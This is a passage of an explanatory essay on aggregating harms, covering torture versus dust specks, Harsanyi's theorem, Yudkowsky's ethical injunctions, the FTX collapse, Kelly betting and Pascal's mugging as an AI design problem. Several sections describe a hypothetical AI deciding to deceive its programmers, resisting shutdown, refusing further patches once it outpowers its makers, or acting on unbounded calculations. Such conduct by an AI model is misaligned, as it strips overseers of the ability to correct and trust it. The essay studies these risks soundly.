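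In *Revisiting Torture vs. Dust Specks*, a LessWrong user argued that anyone who could save a stranger from 50 years of torture by taking a speck in the eye ought to do it, and that those who refuse don't deserve much sympathy. The user admitted having no good way to draw the line when the speck gradually becomes something worse.

An argument in *[SEQ RERUN] Torture vs. Dust Specks* reaches the opposite answer without adding pains across people. In a small version, four people already suffer 0, 1, 2 and 3 units of pain. If each gets one more unit, they suffer 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the first person gets four units instead, they suffer 4, 1, 2 and 3. The amounts are the same and only who suffers them differs, so an impartial judge should be indifferent. With a trillion people spread out in this way, one more unit for everyone is exactly as bad as a trillion units for the first person. The argument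 assumes that torture consists of a trillion speck-sized units and that somebody is already one unit short of it. Someone who thinks torture is different in kind from a speck will reject the first assumption.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The nearest thing to a proof that harms add up came from the economist John Harsanyi in 1955. He considered an observer who ranks gambles affecting a fixed group of people, and made three assumptions. Each person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The observer's preferences satisfy them too. And whenever everyone in the group is indifferent between two gambles, the observer is also indifferent, which economists call a Pareto condition. Harsanyi proved that the observer must then rank gambles by a weighted sum,

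$$W = a_1U_1 + a_2U_2 + \dots + a_nU_n$$

where $U_i$ is person $i$'s expected utility and $a_i$ is a fixed weight. (There may also be a constant, which never affects a choice.)

The Pareto condition means that $W$ can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two gambles, and the same is true for the observer. Only weighted sums always preserve averages in this way.

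To see what the theorem rules out, suppose a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both get a prize or both get nothing. In a second gamble, heads gives the prize to Ann alone and tails gives it to Bob alone. Each has a 50% chance of a prize in both gambles, so if they care only about their own prizes, they are indifferent between the two. An observer who dislikes unequal results prefers the first gamble. This observer can still maximize expected utility, but only by violating the Pareto condition.

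If we strengthen the same condition to say that the observer prefers whatever everyone prefers, it can produce the case for torture. Suppose the victim is chosen at random from $N$ people, so that each person faces either a certain speck or a $1/N$ chance of torture. If $N$ is large enough, everyone who thinks only of their own interests should take the chance, just as people risk a car accident on a trivial errand. The observer must then prefer it too. Opponents can reply that a risk everyone would accept beforehand still leaves one person with 50 years of torture, whose complaint is far stronger than any complaint about a speck. They would say that the observer should look at how people end up, which means giving up the Pareto condition for gambles.

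The theorem also doesn't determine the size of the weights. They could be 1 for the first person, 0.5 for the second, 0.25 for the third and so on, which would again limit the total harm of the specks. To make the weights equal, we need a premise of impartiality and a common scale for different people's utilities, neither of which the axioms provide.

Amartya Sen in the 1970s and John Weymark in 1991 objected that even an equally weighted sum of utilities might not be a sum of well-being. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers describe how people choose between gambles, and a cautious person's numbers may rise more slowly than her well-being does. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 16 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 8, while a pair with 36 and 0 has only 6. Harsanyi's formula ranks the first pair higher, although the second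 has more total well-being, 36 units against 32. Harsanyi's defenders answer that we have no better measure of how good a life is than the gambles a person would accept for it. Either way, the objection does little to support choosing the specks, because the observer still adds up some quantity across people, and with equal weights enough specks will outweigh the torture.

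## The limits the community set on calculation by humans

Anyone who adds up harms across people will sometimes calculate that a terrible act, such as killing one person to save five, is for the best. Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen. But in October 2008, nine months after he told readers to "shut up and multiply", he published two posts warning them not to act on such results. He argued that humans who want the best consequences have good reason to distrust some of their own calculations.

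### Corrupted hardware

Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) starts from the history of revolutions. People who overthrow a corrupt ruler often sincerely believe that they will govern better, and then power corrupts them too. Yudkowsky argues that ancestors who seized power with a clear conscience and then used it for themselves left more descendants, so humans inherited both tendencies without any conscious plan to cheat. He calls the resulting brain "corrupted hardware". People can't detect the fault by introspection, because a distorted judgment feels like a plain fact about the world.

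A strong conviction that seizing power would help everyone is weak evidence that it would. Suppose it would help in one case out of 100, would-be leaders always recognise that case, and self-interest produces the same conviction in 20% of the other 99. Then about 21 would-be leaders in 100 feel sure, and only one of them is right.

Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule that, for the good of the tribe, people should not cheat to seize power even when doing so would benefit the tribe. The wording sounds contradictory, but he prefers "would benefit" to "seems to benefit" because people would reply that in their case the benefit is real.

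Yudkowsky then turns to the philosophers' example in which pushing one innocent person in front of a train is certain to save five. He suggests a possible reply, that no human can be that certain, but that a society of AIs that power doesn't corrupt would be right to kill the one. He then calls this reply a dodge, because people are sometimes forced to make such choices. Every legal system, for example, accepts that catching the guilty means jailing some innocent people.

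If a well-designed AI decided to sacrifice one person to save five, he wouldn't treat that as an alarm signal, although he would expect a superintelligence to find a better third option. He thinks corruption by power is a specific biological adaptation that wouldn't appear in an AI's code. The rule thus compensates for a human defect, and unrestricted calculation remains the standard for a mind without it. One of the first commenters noted that philosophers such as R. M. Hare had already made this distinction. Hare imagined an archangel who could work out the best act every time, and thought that ordinary people need firm principles instead.

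Exempting machines from these limits assumes that someone has built one without the human tendency to make self-serving excuses. Yudkowsky was picturing a program whose makers had got its goals right. A system that learns from human writing might pick up the same tendency from it.

### Rules that stop the calculation

Yudkowsky did want restrictions on an unfinished AI. His *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), published six days later, imagines one that decides it should deceive its programmers. He took such a decision as a strong sign that something had gone wrong with the AI's goals. He would want it to shut down automatically, without recalculating, because an AI with faulty goals would probably decide to stay on. He admitted that he hadn't worked out the mathematics. The idea predated his advice to people, as his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) already had a section on ethical injunctions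 for machines.

For people, an ethical injunction is a rule against doing something even when your brain has concluded that it's right. Yudkowsky gives two reasons for such rules. One is corrupted hardware, and the other is that some acts are "black swan bets", which usually go well but occasionally end in a disaster the person didn't account for. His main example is self-deception. A comforting false belief may do no harm for years, until the believer finds a lump and prays instead of seeing a doctor.

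Yudkowsky also proposes a rule against ever murdering an innocent person who has helped you, and tests it against a real case. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs boarded a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A watchman found them but agreed to keep quiet because he thought they were fleeing the Gestapo. They thanked him without warning him and sank the ferry, killing 18 people. Yudkowsky thinks Germany probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he can't bring himself to condemn the saboteurs. Later in the post he says he doesn't know whether he can endorse injunctions that hold in every possible situation.

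Yudkowsky would not trust a second calculation that included corruption and black swans and still favored robbing the bank, because it would run on the same brain as the first. He adds that when people revise their ethics this way, they always become more lenient. If that is true, it suggests bias, because correcting honest mistakes should sometimes make people stricter.

### When a rule beats the calculation

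A person who adopts an injunction can still be maximizing expected utility, but over policies rather than single acts. Consider the occasions when she feels sure that breaking the rule would do good. Say she is right in a share $q$ of them, each worth a gain $G$, and each mistake costs $L$. She does better by always keeping the rule if

$$(1-q)\,L > q\,G$$

For the would-be leaders above, $q$ is about 5%. Following the rule is better unless a justified seizure of power does at least 20 times as much good as an unjustified one does harm.

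Rules also save effort. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler) that he had spent six months trying to eat less meat by considering each meal on its merits. He would think for four minutes and then get a steak and cheese sandwich. He succeeded only when he stopped eating meat altogether, and he kept to that rule even though he had no objection in principle to meat from happy animals.

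People also adjust their behavior to the rules others follow. In an example from LessWrong's *Ethical injunction*, a man planning a murder confesses only because he expects the priest to keep silent. If priests made an exception for murderers, murderers would stop confessing, and the priests would have no secrets to reveal.

The priest's case is weaker if nobody will ever learn that he broke the rule. The inequality also depends on the stakes, so a person who believes that billions of lives depend on her can make $G$ large enough to justify breaking the rule. Yudkowsky could answer that a corrupted mind is especially likely to invent enormous stakes, but this answer works only if $q$ shrinks as fast as $G$ grows. A person who somehow knew that she was facing a real exception would have no reason to keep the rule. Without that knowledge, a person who keeps the rule is much like the resolute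 chooser in the Allais game, who sticks to a plan that she would now prefer to drop, but the person keeping the rule also has grounds to distrust what she now prefers.

### Invented numbers

A calculation can also fail because someone made up the inputs. In July 2008, Yudkowsky's *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* advised against turning a gut feeling into a number and then treating the number as a measurement. His example was a conference talk about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that was about to start up near Geneva. The speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the papers arguing that the collider was safe contained an error, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would destroy the world if they did. Yudkowsky didn't dispute the worry, but he objected that the figures were made up and sounded authoritative. They also implied that another physics paper might settle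 the matter, when the speaker could have given the same two numbers whatever the papers contained. He preferred to debate the general rule of banning any experiment whose safety argument might be wrong.

He admitted that this was inconsistent. A device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the collider, yet he didn't think he could make a million equally confident statements and be wrong only once. He didn't resolve the inconsistency, because adjusting one number to fit the other wouldn't make him more accurate. He had been much less forgiving of readers who preferred a googolplex of hiccups to one shark attack.

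Hanson disagreed in the comments. He advised making up a number and revising it at the slightest sign that it was inconsistent with the others. Karnofsky also thinks such numbers can mean something, because most people can soon be trained to make predictions where the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. But this training requires many checkable predictions, and nobody gets practice at predicting the end of the world. He also worries about knowledge that is hard to put into a calculation. For example, a founder may have calculated that an employee should have two bosses, while an experienced colleague expects trouble simply because successful organisations rarely do this, but can't say what will go wrong.

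The rule "do the math, then go with your gut" is a compromise between these positions. *Do the math, then burn the math and go with your gut* traces it to 1906, when the economist Alfred Marshall described how he used mathematics as shorthand, translated the result into English, found examples from real life and burned the mathematics. In 2011 a LessWrong user discussing the Amanda Knox murder case gave the community's version, which was to list the facts on each side, give each a numerical weight, burn the paper and go with your gut. Yudkowsky endorsed this description.

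The rule protects well against invented numbers, because nobody acts on the total, but it does little about corrupted hardware. Self-interest affects intuition at least as much as arithmetic, so someone whose intuition favors robbing the bank still needs the injunction.

### Double or nothing with the Earth

Bankman-Fried relied on a rough expected-value estimate when he started FTX. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, that he had put the chance of any success at 20%, which made him the most optimistic person at his trading firm, Alameda Research. He multiplied this by what the biggest exchanges earned and decided to go ahead. By the interview, in April 2022, he was the largest single source of money committed to the movement's projects. His Future Fund was one of LessWrong's main funders.

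In the conversation with Cowen, recorded a few months earlier, Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian and felt strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to total welfare. Cowen offered him a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths would not affect each other, and wondered how anyone could know that the offer was real. With those caveats, he accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that he would end up with nothing, he answered that he might end up in "an enormously valuable existence."

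For ten rounds, the chance of winning every time and the expected number of Earths are

$$0.51^{10} \approx 0.0012, \qquad 0.51^{10} \times 2^{10} \approx 1.22$$

After 10 rounds, there is about a 0.1% chance of 1,024 Earths, and otherwise nothing is left. After 100 rounds, the expected number of Earths is about 7, but the chance that anyone is alive is roughly 6 in $10^{30}$. Each further round raises the expected number by 2%, so a player who maximizes it never has a reason to stop. If he never stops, he loses everything with probability 1.

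Expected utility theory requires someone to play only if we add the premise that each new Earth is worth as much as the first. This is the premise behind "shut up and multiply", applied to planets. Someone whose utility is the square root of the number of Earths would refuse the first round, because playing has an expected utility of 0.72 and keeping the one Earth has a utility of 1.

### Betting for growth

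Gamblers have a well-known alternative to staking everything. In 1956 John Larry Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, asked what share of their money they should bet if they can make the same favourable bet again and again. On an even-money bet, a player who stakes a share $f$ multiplies her money by $1+f$ when she wins and by $1-f$ when she loses. In the long run she wins a share $p$ of the rounds, so the logarithm of her wealth grows each round by about

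$$g(f) = p\,\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\,\ln(1-f)$$

This is largest when $f = 2p - 1$. *The Kelly Criterion* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a player with $100, and 300 tosses. If she bets a dollar each time, she can expect to make $60. If she follows Kelly and bets 20% of whatever she has, she will typically end up with about $42,000.

With Cowen's odds, Kelly's share is only 2%. The next table shows 1,000 rounds at 51%, starting with $100. The typical result is the median, so half of players do at least that well.

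| Share staked each round | Typical result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Kelly) | $122 | $149 |
| 10% (five times Kelly) | $5 | $737 |
| 100% | $0 | about $40 billion |

The average in the bottom row comes entirely from winning 1,000 times in a row, which is far too unlikely ever to happen.

Bankman-Fried knew Kelly's rule and rejected it. In a 2020 Twitter thread he imagined a person with $100,000 who is offered one bet that pays 10,000 times the stake but wins 10% of the time. Under Kelly's rule, the person would stake about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would stake about $50,000, because he wanted to give the money away and the world's problems could absorb trillions. Constantin replies in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that Bankman-Fried misunderstood the rule's origin. He treated it as a matter of taste, suited to people who value each extra dollar less than the last,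 but Kelly derived it from the aim of having the most money after many bets.

She is right about the derivation, but it doesn't refute him. The economist Paul Samuelson objected in 1979 that Kelly's rule maximizes expected utility only for people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. *Bet Sizing at the Frontier* (Dubach 2026) retells the dispute. Someone who values the ten-billionth dollar as much as the first makes no error in arithmetic by preferring the larger average, and Constantin concedes this.

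Her better argument is that donated money has diminishing returns, because the first million dollars pays for the best staff and projects and later millions pay for worse ones. She quotes Scott Alexander's joke that the first dollar funds a superb team of lobbyists and the ten-billionth funds a hobo with a misspelling of "lobbyist" scrawled on his shirt. If she is right, even a perfectly selfless donor should avoid betting a whole fortune at double-or-nothing.

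Dubach adds that Kelly's formula needs the true probability of winning, which investors seldom have. If a player believes the 51% coin lands heads 60% of the time, she will stake 20% of her money on each toss and typically lose about 1.6% of her total per round. A founder who overrates his own chances can therefore go broke while following the formula exactly.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, generalized the idea behind Kelly's rule in late 2022. His theory, "geometric rationality", often replaces the ordinary average with the geometric one, in which you raise each outcome to the power of its probability and multiply the results. It sometimes recommends tossing a coin between two options for fairness, as Machina's mother does with her one treat, which violates the independence axiom. Someone following a purely geometric rule would refuse Cowen's game, because any chance of zero makes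 the geometric average zero. But every available option carries some chance of human extinction, so all of them would score zero and the rule couldn't rank them. Kelly's gambler avoids this by holding most of her money back, but an extinction risk puts the whole Earth at stake.

### Two readings of the FTX collapse

FTX collapsed in November 2022 after using billions of dollars of its customers' money to prop up Alameda. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later. At his sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan called him a man willing to flip a coin on "the continued existence of life on earth". Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, set this remark beside the passage from his interview with Bankman-Fried. An appeals court has upheld the conviction and the 25-year sentence (McGreevy, 2026, *Convicted crypto fraudster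 seeking Trump pardon loses bid*).

On one reading, Bankman-Fried followed the ideal. Constantin thinks FTX undeniably practised what he preached about risk, for example by borrowing against a token it had issued itself. Haghani and White (2022), in *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle*, suggest that his near-total lack of risk aversion may explain his story better than anything else, and say they have never met anyone else who made important financial decisions that way. According to Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023), Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend, testified at the trial that he talked about flipping a coin that might destroy the world, as long as a win would make it twice as good. Michigan Public (2023) reports her saying that he ran his businesses with the same attitude.

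But a taste for risk explains the huge bets much better than it explains the lies. A risk-neutral altruist can gamble with his own fortune, but taking customers' deposits puts the losses on people who never agreed to the bet. A utilitarian calculation has to include those losses and the damage to every cause he supported.

On the other reading, Bankman-Fried ignored safeguards that the community had published long before. In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky gives "stealing from banks to fund my altruistic projects" as an example of something he doesn't do. Effective altruists were linking to the post on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In it, Yudkowsky predicts something very close to this case, in which a man who controls billions concludes that the usual rules don't apply to him.

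Ellison's testimony complicates this defence. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie’*, she says Bankman-Fried had considered the ways utilitarians justify rules against lying and stealing, and believed that they "didn't work". One contributor to Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) was not surprised that a movement with broadly utilitarian habits would sometimes slide into letting ends justify means, even if its official principles leave room for firm constraints. The same discussion also includes the question of why anyone should judge a moral theory by people who fail to live up to it.

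He may not have meant any of it. Futurism notes that he had called the "ethics stuff" mostly a front, and plenty of people commit fraud without a theory to justify it. If he was sincere, the case exposes a weakness in the injunctions. Yudkowsky rests them on an argument about consequences, so a person who accepts the ideal but rejects the argument has nothing left to stop him, whereas someone who simply thinks stealing is wrong doesn't need the argument.

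## Pascal's mugging as a problem in designing an AI

Bankman-Fried's coin had good odds, but expected utility can also recommend a gamble that will almost certainly fail if the prize is big enough. This worried Yudkowsky long before FTX existed. In the summer of 2006 he discussed a version of the problem with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff, who shared his interest in the theory of AI. He posted it on Overcoming Bias on 19 October 2007 as *Pascal's Mugging*. He had no satisfactory answer and invited analytic philosophers who read the blog to find one.

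In the post, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the Matrix (the simulated world of the 1999 film) to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. Most of us would laugh and keep the money. Yudkowsky asked what an AI would do if it estimated the probability that the threat was real and multiplied it by the number of lives at stake.

### Short programs and enormous numbers

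An agent that learns from experience needs some probabilities to start from. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to assign them, now known as Solomonoff induction. It treats each hypothesis about the world as a computer program that generates observations. The agent discards the programs that conflict with what it has seen and weights the others by length:

$$P(h) \propto 2^{-K(h)}$$

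Here $K(h)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for hypothesis $h$, so each extra bit halves the probability. If the agent has seen 0101010101, "repeat 01 forever" gets more weight than a program that stores those ten digits followed by a long arbitrary string. The formula is a precise version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

No computer can carry out the full procedure, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce an output, but it is still a standard ideal in AI theory. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined it with the maximization of expected reward in a theoretical agent called AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a "bounded analogue" of Solomonoff induction that a real machine could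 run.

The weakness he noticed is that the formula counts the length of a program but ignores the time and memory needed to run it. A program that prints a trillion zeros is hardly longer than one that prints a thousand, though it has a billion times as much to print. The up-arrow notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth takes this much further. One arrow means raising to a power, and each additional arrow means repeating the previous operation:

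| Expression | Same as | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 3^3 | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| 3^^3 | 3^(3^3) | 7,625,597,484,987 |
| 3^^^3 | 3^^(3^^3) | A tower of powers with 7,625,597,484,987 threes |
| 3^^^^3 | 3^^^(3^^^3) | The last of about 3^^^3 towers, each with as many threes as the number before it |

A program of a few lines can compute any of these numbers, given unlimited time and memory. If the person being mugged hesitates, the mugger can add an arrow. Suppose this makes the program ten bits longer. The probability then falls by a factor of 1,024, while the number of victims goes from 3^^^3 to 3^^^^3.

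### What a tiny probability does to 3^^^^3

Yudkowsky conceded that magic powers are far more complicated than the words suggest. The hypothesis has to describe our world as a simulation inside a much larger one, where computers can run programs of any finite size, and it has to include contact between the mugger and someone in that larger world. Allowing a billion bits for this description, or about 125 megabytes, gives a probability with roughly 301 million zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

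The number 3^^4, a tower of only four threes, has about 3.6 trillion digits. Multiplying it by the tiny probability removes 301 million of them, less than a hundredth of a percent, so the product still has about 3.6 trillion digits. With a fifth three in the tower, the number of digits is itself a number 3.6 trillion digits long, and the multiplication still removes only 301 million digits. The number 3^^^3 is a far taller tower, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger again. For practical purposes, multiplying 3^^^^3 by the probability leaves it unchanged.

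One of the first commenters objected that anyone who can imagine 3^^^^3 victims can also imagine a probability of one in 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky answered that the AI has to calculate the probability and can't just pick one. Under Solomonoff's formula, a hypothesis gets a probability that low only if its shortest program has more bits than the observable universe has atoms, and the program for the mugger's story is much shorter. An event also doesn't become less likely just because it would be terrible. The first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they couldn't rule it out just because it would kill everyone.

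### Why other gods don't help

The name comes from Pascal's wager, the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God. If God exists, believers gain an infinite reward, so even a small chance that he exists makes belief the better bet. A common reply is that there are many possible gods. For every god who rewards Christians, there could be one who rewards Muslims, or one who lets only atheists into Heaven, whom Yudkowsky called "Professor God". Any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so belief and disbelief are equally good bets.

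This doesn't work when the stakes are finite. Write $p_R$ for the probability that the 3^^^^3 people die if the AI refuses to pay, and $p_P$ for the probability that they die if it pays. The expected number of lives that paying saves is

$$(p_R - p_P) \times N, \qquad N = 3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$$

This is zero only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. If they first differ at the billionth decimal place, the result is still effectively 3^^^^3 lives gained or lost.

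Some readers thought paying was exactly as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, since the mugger might kill everyone only if you *do* pay. One of them compared the threat to typing QWERTYUIOP, which might, for all we know, cause or prevent endless deaths in some world outside ours. Nobody has made a threat about QWERTYUIOP, but the mugger has made a claim, and it would be odd if his words were no evidence at all. Yudkowsky doubted that the probabilities would be equal even for QWERTYUIOP. "Typing this kills them" and "typing this saves them" are different hypotheses, with programs that may differ in length, and an AI that isn't trying to make their probabilities equal will compute the difference.

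The difference could also favour refusing. Someone with such powers hardly needs five dollars, so the demand may be a sign that he is lying or running a test. Yudkowsky replied that a negative difference would be the same problem. The AI would keep its money, but only because of a guess about beings outside the universe, and another guess of that kind could lead it to sacrifice the Earth. So refusing to pay doesn't show that a machine is safe from the mugging.

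### Why a machine might not laugh

People dismiss the mugger as a philosopher after easy money and plan for the world they expect to live in. Yudkowsky didn't know which instinct protects them. They may resist arguments that anyone could make, or they may ignore very small probabilities. Programmers who write only the expected utility formula have left that instinct out. "An AI is its code," he wrote, and a chip runs its code whether or not the code is reasonable. Somebody might try the mugging on such a machine as a joke, and a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 people would then outweigh everyone on Earth.

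Several readers wanted ordinary engineering safeguards, so that no single flaw could be disastrous. Yudkowsky thought that patches for particular cases would fail once an AI was more powerful than its makers and refused further patches. Another reader doubted that a machine with this flaw could do any damage, because it would have to work through every equally complex hypothesis before acting and would have made almost no progress by the time the last proton decayed.

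All of this concerns an AI whose designers write down a prior and a utility function and base its every decision on the resulting calculation. Yudkowsky's worry was reasonable for such a design, and the design turned out to have a more basic fault as well.

### De Blanc's theorem

One of the early commenters recalled hearing from de Blanc that any consistent utility function must have an upper limit. Two months after the post, de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, published a theorem along these lines. He represents the world as an unknown function that turns each possible action into an outcome, with actions and outcomes coded as whole numbers. The agent has tried a finite number of actions so far. The theorem has three conditions:

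- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has observed.
- These probabilities never fall below some positive lower bound that a computer could work out from the program. (A computer need not be able to work out the probabilities themselves.)
- Utility has no limit, and its size is always at least that of some computable function that also has no limit.

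Solomonoff's prior satisfies the first two conditions, and a utility function that counts lives satisfies the third. De Blanc proved that the expected utility of any untried action $k$,

$$EU(k) = \sum_f p(f)\,U(f(k))$$

then does not converge. As the agent adds more hypotheses $f$, the running total never settles on a number.

The proof uses a relative of the Busy Beaver numbers, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Suppose all possible programs are numbered, and let $B(j)$ be the largest output for action $k$ among programs numbered up to $j$, ignoring those that never finish. $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If some computable function $F$ stayed larger than $B$, we could write a program that finds its own number on the list and outputs the value of $F$ at that number. $B$ would then be at least as large as $F$ there, which is a contradiction.

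For each $j$, de Blanc builds a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen but predicts that action $k$ will lead to an outcome at least $B(j)$ in size, good or bad. The probability of this hypothesis cannot shrink faster than some computable function allows, but $B$ infinitely often grows faster. The expected utility sum therefore contains infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it cannot converge. For example, if the hypotheses have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and utilities of 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on, the products are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and the running total alternates between 1 and 0.

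This can happen without a mugger. The expected utilities of paying five dollars, refusing, and going out to lunch are all undefined, so the agent can't rank them. A real machine would stop after considering a finite number of hypotheses and get an answer, but the answer could depend on where it stopped.

Bounded utility functions always give a sum that converges, so a computable utility function avoids the problem if and only if it is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) extends the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly, as AIXI does. It assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc admits this may be his most questionable assumption, since it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. He suggests that a bounded utility function might be the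 simplest solution, though it has its own drawbacks.

The theorem does not affect Hutter's original AIXI, because AIXI's rewards have a fixed maximum. The problem arises when designers want such an agent to pursue something without a maximum, such as the number of lives saved. Researchers are still developing this extension. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) appears to be the first work to rigorously define a general class of utility functions for these agents.

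### Bostrom's dialogue

The case reached academic philosophy through *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*. Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with the name but leaves out AI and Solomonoff. In the dialogue, a mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring Pascal ten times the value of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses, but admits that there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger then raises the offer to 2,000 times the wallet's value. Pascal replies that he finds this promise much less credible, because he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres.

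The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has such powers, and will use them to keep any promise he makes, at one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which gives

$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ quadrillion}}{10 \text{ quadrillion}} - 1 = 99$$

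happy days of expected profit. Pascal says he has begun to doubt the mathematics of infinity. The mugger assures him that his powers are strictly finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

In Bostrom's version, Pascal makes his assumptions explicit by telling the mugger that his utility has no upper limit, that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and that he rejects risk aversion. The days are his own, so the argument doesn't require adding up utility across people. But Pascal also makes a mistake that Yudkowsky's AI does not. When the mugger promises livres, Pascal lowers the probability as the promise grows, but when the mugger promises happy days by magic, he names one probability for every promise before hearing the amount. He could have said that 1,000 quadrillion days was less credible than ten. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger here because Solomonoff's prior determines how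 fast the probability can fall, and it doesn't fall fast enough to offset the growth of the promise.

Other philosophers have written sequels in the same form, and critics of work on AI risk have called the case for that work a Pascal's mugging. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the mugging to show how dangerous a flawed decision theory could be in a superintelligent machine.

### Three months before "shut up and multiply"

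At the end of his post, Yudkowsky said that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay the mugger just because paying seemed rational. In January 2008 he told readers who felt uneasy about gambling with 400 lives that their feelings counted for almost nothing against the calculation.

Yudkowsky had been just as strict about large numbers in October. When a reader remarked that killing 3^^^^^3 puppies doesn't feel much worse than killing 3^^^^3, he gave the reader a mock prize for scope insensitivity. Small probabilities don't explain what sets the mugging apart either. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, he mentions the idea that 1,000 dollars is too much to pay for a 0.0000000001% chance of saving a life, and notes that we act on it whenever we sneeze without calling a doctor. Multiplication gives the same answer, since paying would mean valuing one life at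 1,000 trillion dollars. In the mugging, multiplication favors paying because the stake is large enough to outweigh the tiny probability.

Yudkowsky can be partly defended. The example with 400 lives gives the probabilities, and people's answers change with its wording. In the mugging, the AI gets its probability for the mugger's story from a formula that might be wrong, and Yudkowsky's refusal doesn't depend on the wording of the threat. He also said that it didn't feel as if 3^^^^3 lives were really at stake, even at a tiny probability, which sounds more like distrust of the number than indifference to the victims. And since he held that we can correct intuitions only with other intuitions, he could consistently let a strong one count against a formula.

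But he gave no rule for when to do this, and wrote that he might have an answer if he could formalize whatever made him unwilling to pay. In January he accepted that harms to separate people add up in full and that we should weight them by their probability. On those premises, keeping the five dollars is right only if the chance that paying would save everyone is below roughly one in 3^^^^3, and Solomonoff's prior gives no reason to think the chance is that low.

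The danger of exploitation doesn't give an expected utility maximizer a reason to refuse the mugger. One reader complained that anyone could "yank my chain" with a few unfounded claims and a big enough number. This resembles the money pump that Yudkowsky later used against people with Allais preferences, but the person who pays the mugger hasn't made herself worse off for certain by her own standards. She believes that each five dollars buys an enormous expected benefit. Even if paying attracts more muggers who take everything she owns, her loss is trivial next to 3^^^^3 lives, so paying still has the higher expected utility.

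Readers who chose the dust specks over the torture were also surer of their answer than of the argument against it. They could have defended it in the same words Yudkowsky used, but he told them that they were being incoherent.

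## Proposed answers to Pascal's mugging and their costs

Yudkowsky refused to pay the mugger, but he had no rule that required him to refuse. Since 2007, he and others have proposed several. Each lowers the probability of the mugger's story, limits the value of the lives, or changes how probability and value combine. Anyone who rejects all such rules has to pay the five dollars and argue that this is reasonable.

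### Dividing by the number of people at stake

Hanson proposed dividing a claim's probability by N when the claim is that one person's choice decides the fate of N others. In such a case there is one chooser and N people affected, so someone picked at random from everybody who ever exists has at most about a 1 in N chance of being the chooser. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, called this adjustment a leverage penalty and said he couldn't yet see a good alternative.

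The mugger can now add as many arrows as he likes, because 1/N times N is always 1. But one life for five dollars, on average, is still a bargain. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the victim then haggles the mugger down to a penny for a five-hundredth as many lives, and walks off whistling. Yudkowsky would therefore keep Solomonoff's penalty for long programs as well:

$$P(h) \propto \frac{2^{-K(h)}}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(h) \times N \propto 2^{-K(h)}$$

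If probabilities shrink as fast as the outcomes grow, paying a mugger whose story takes a billion bits to describe saves about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ lives on average, which isn't worth five dollars. Expected utilities should also converge. De Blanc's theorem that they don't assumes a computable lower bound on the probabilities, and here there is no such bound.

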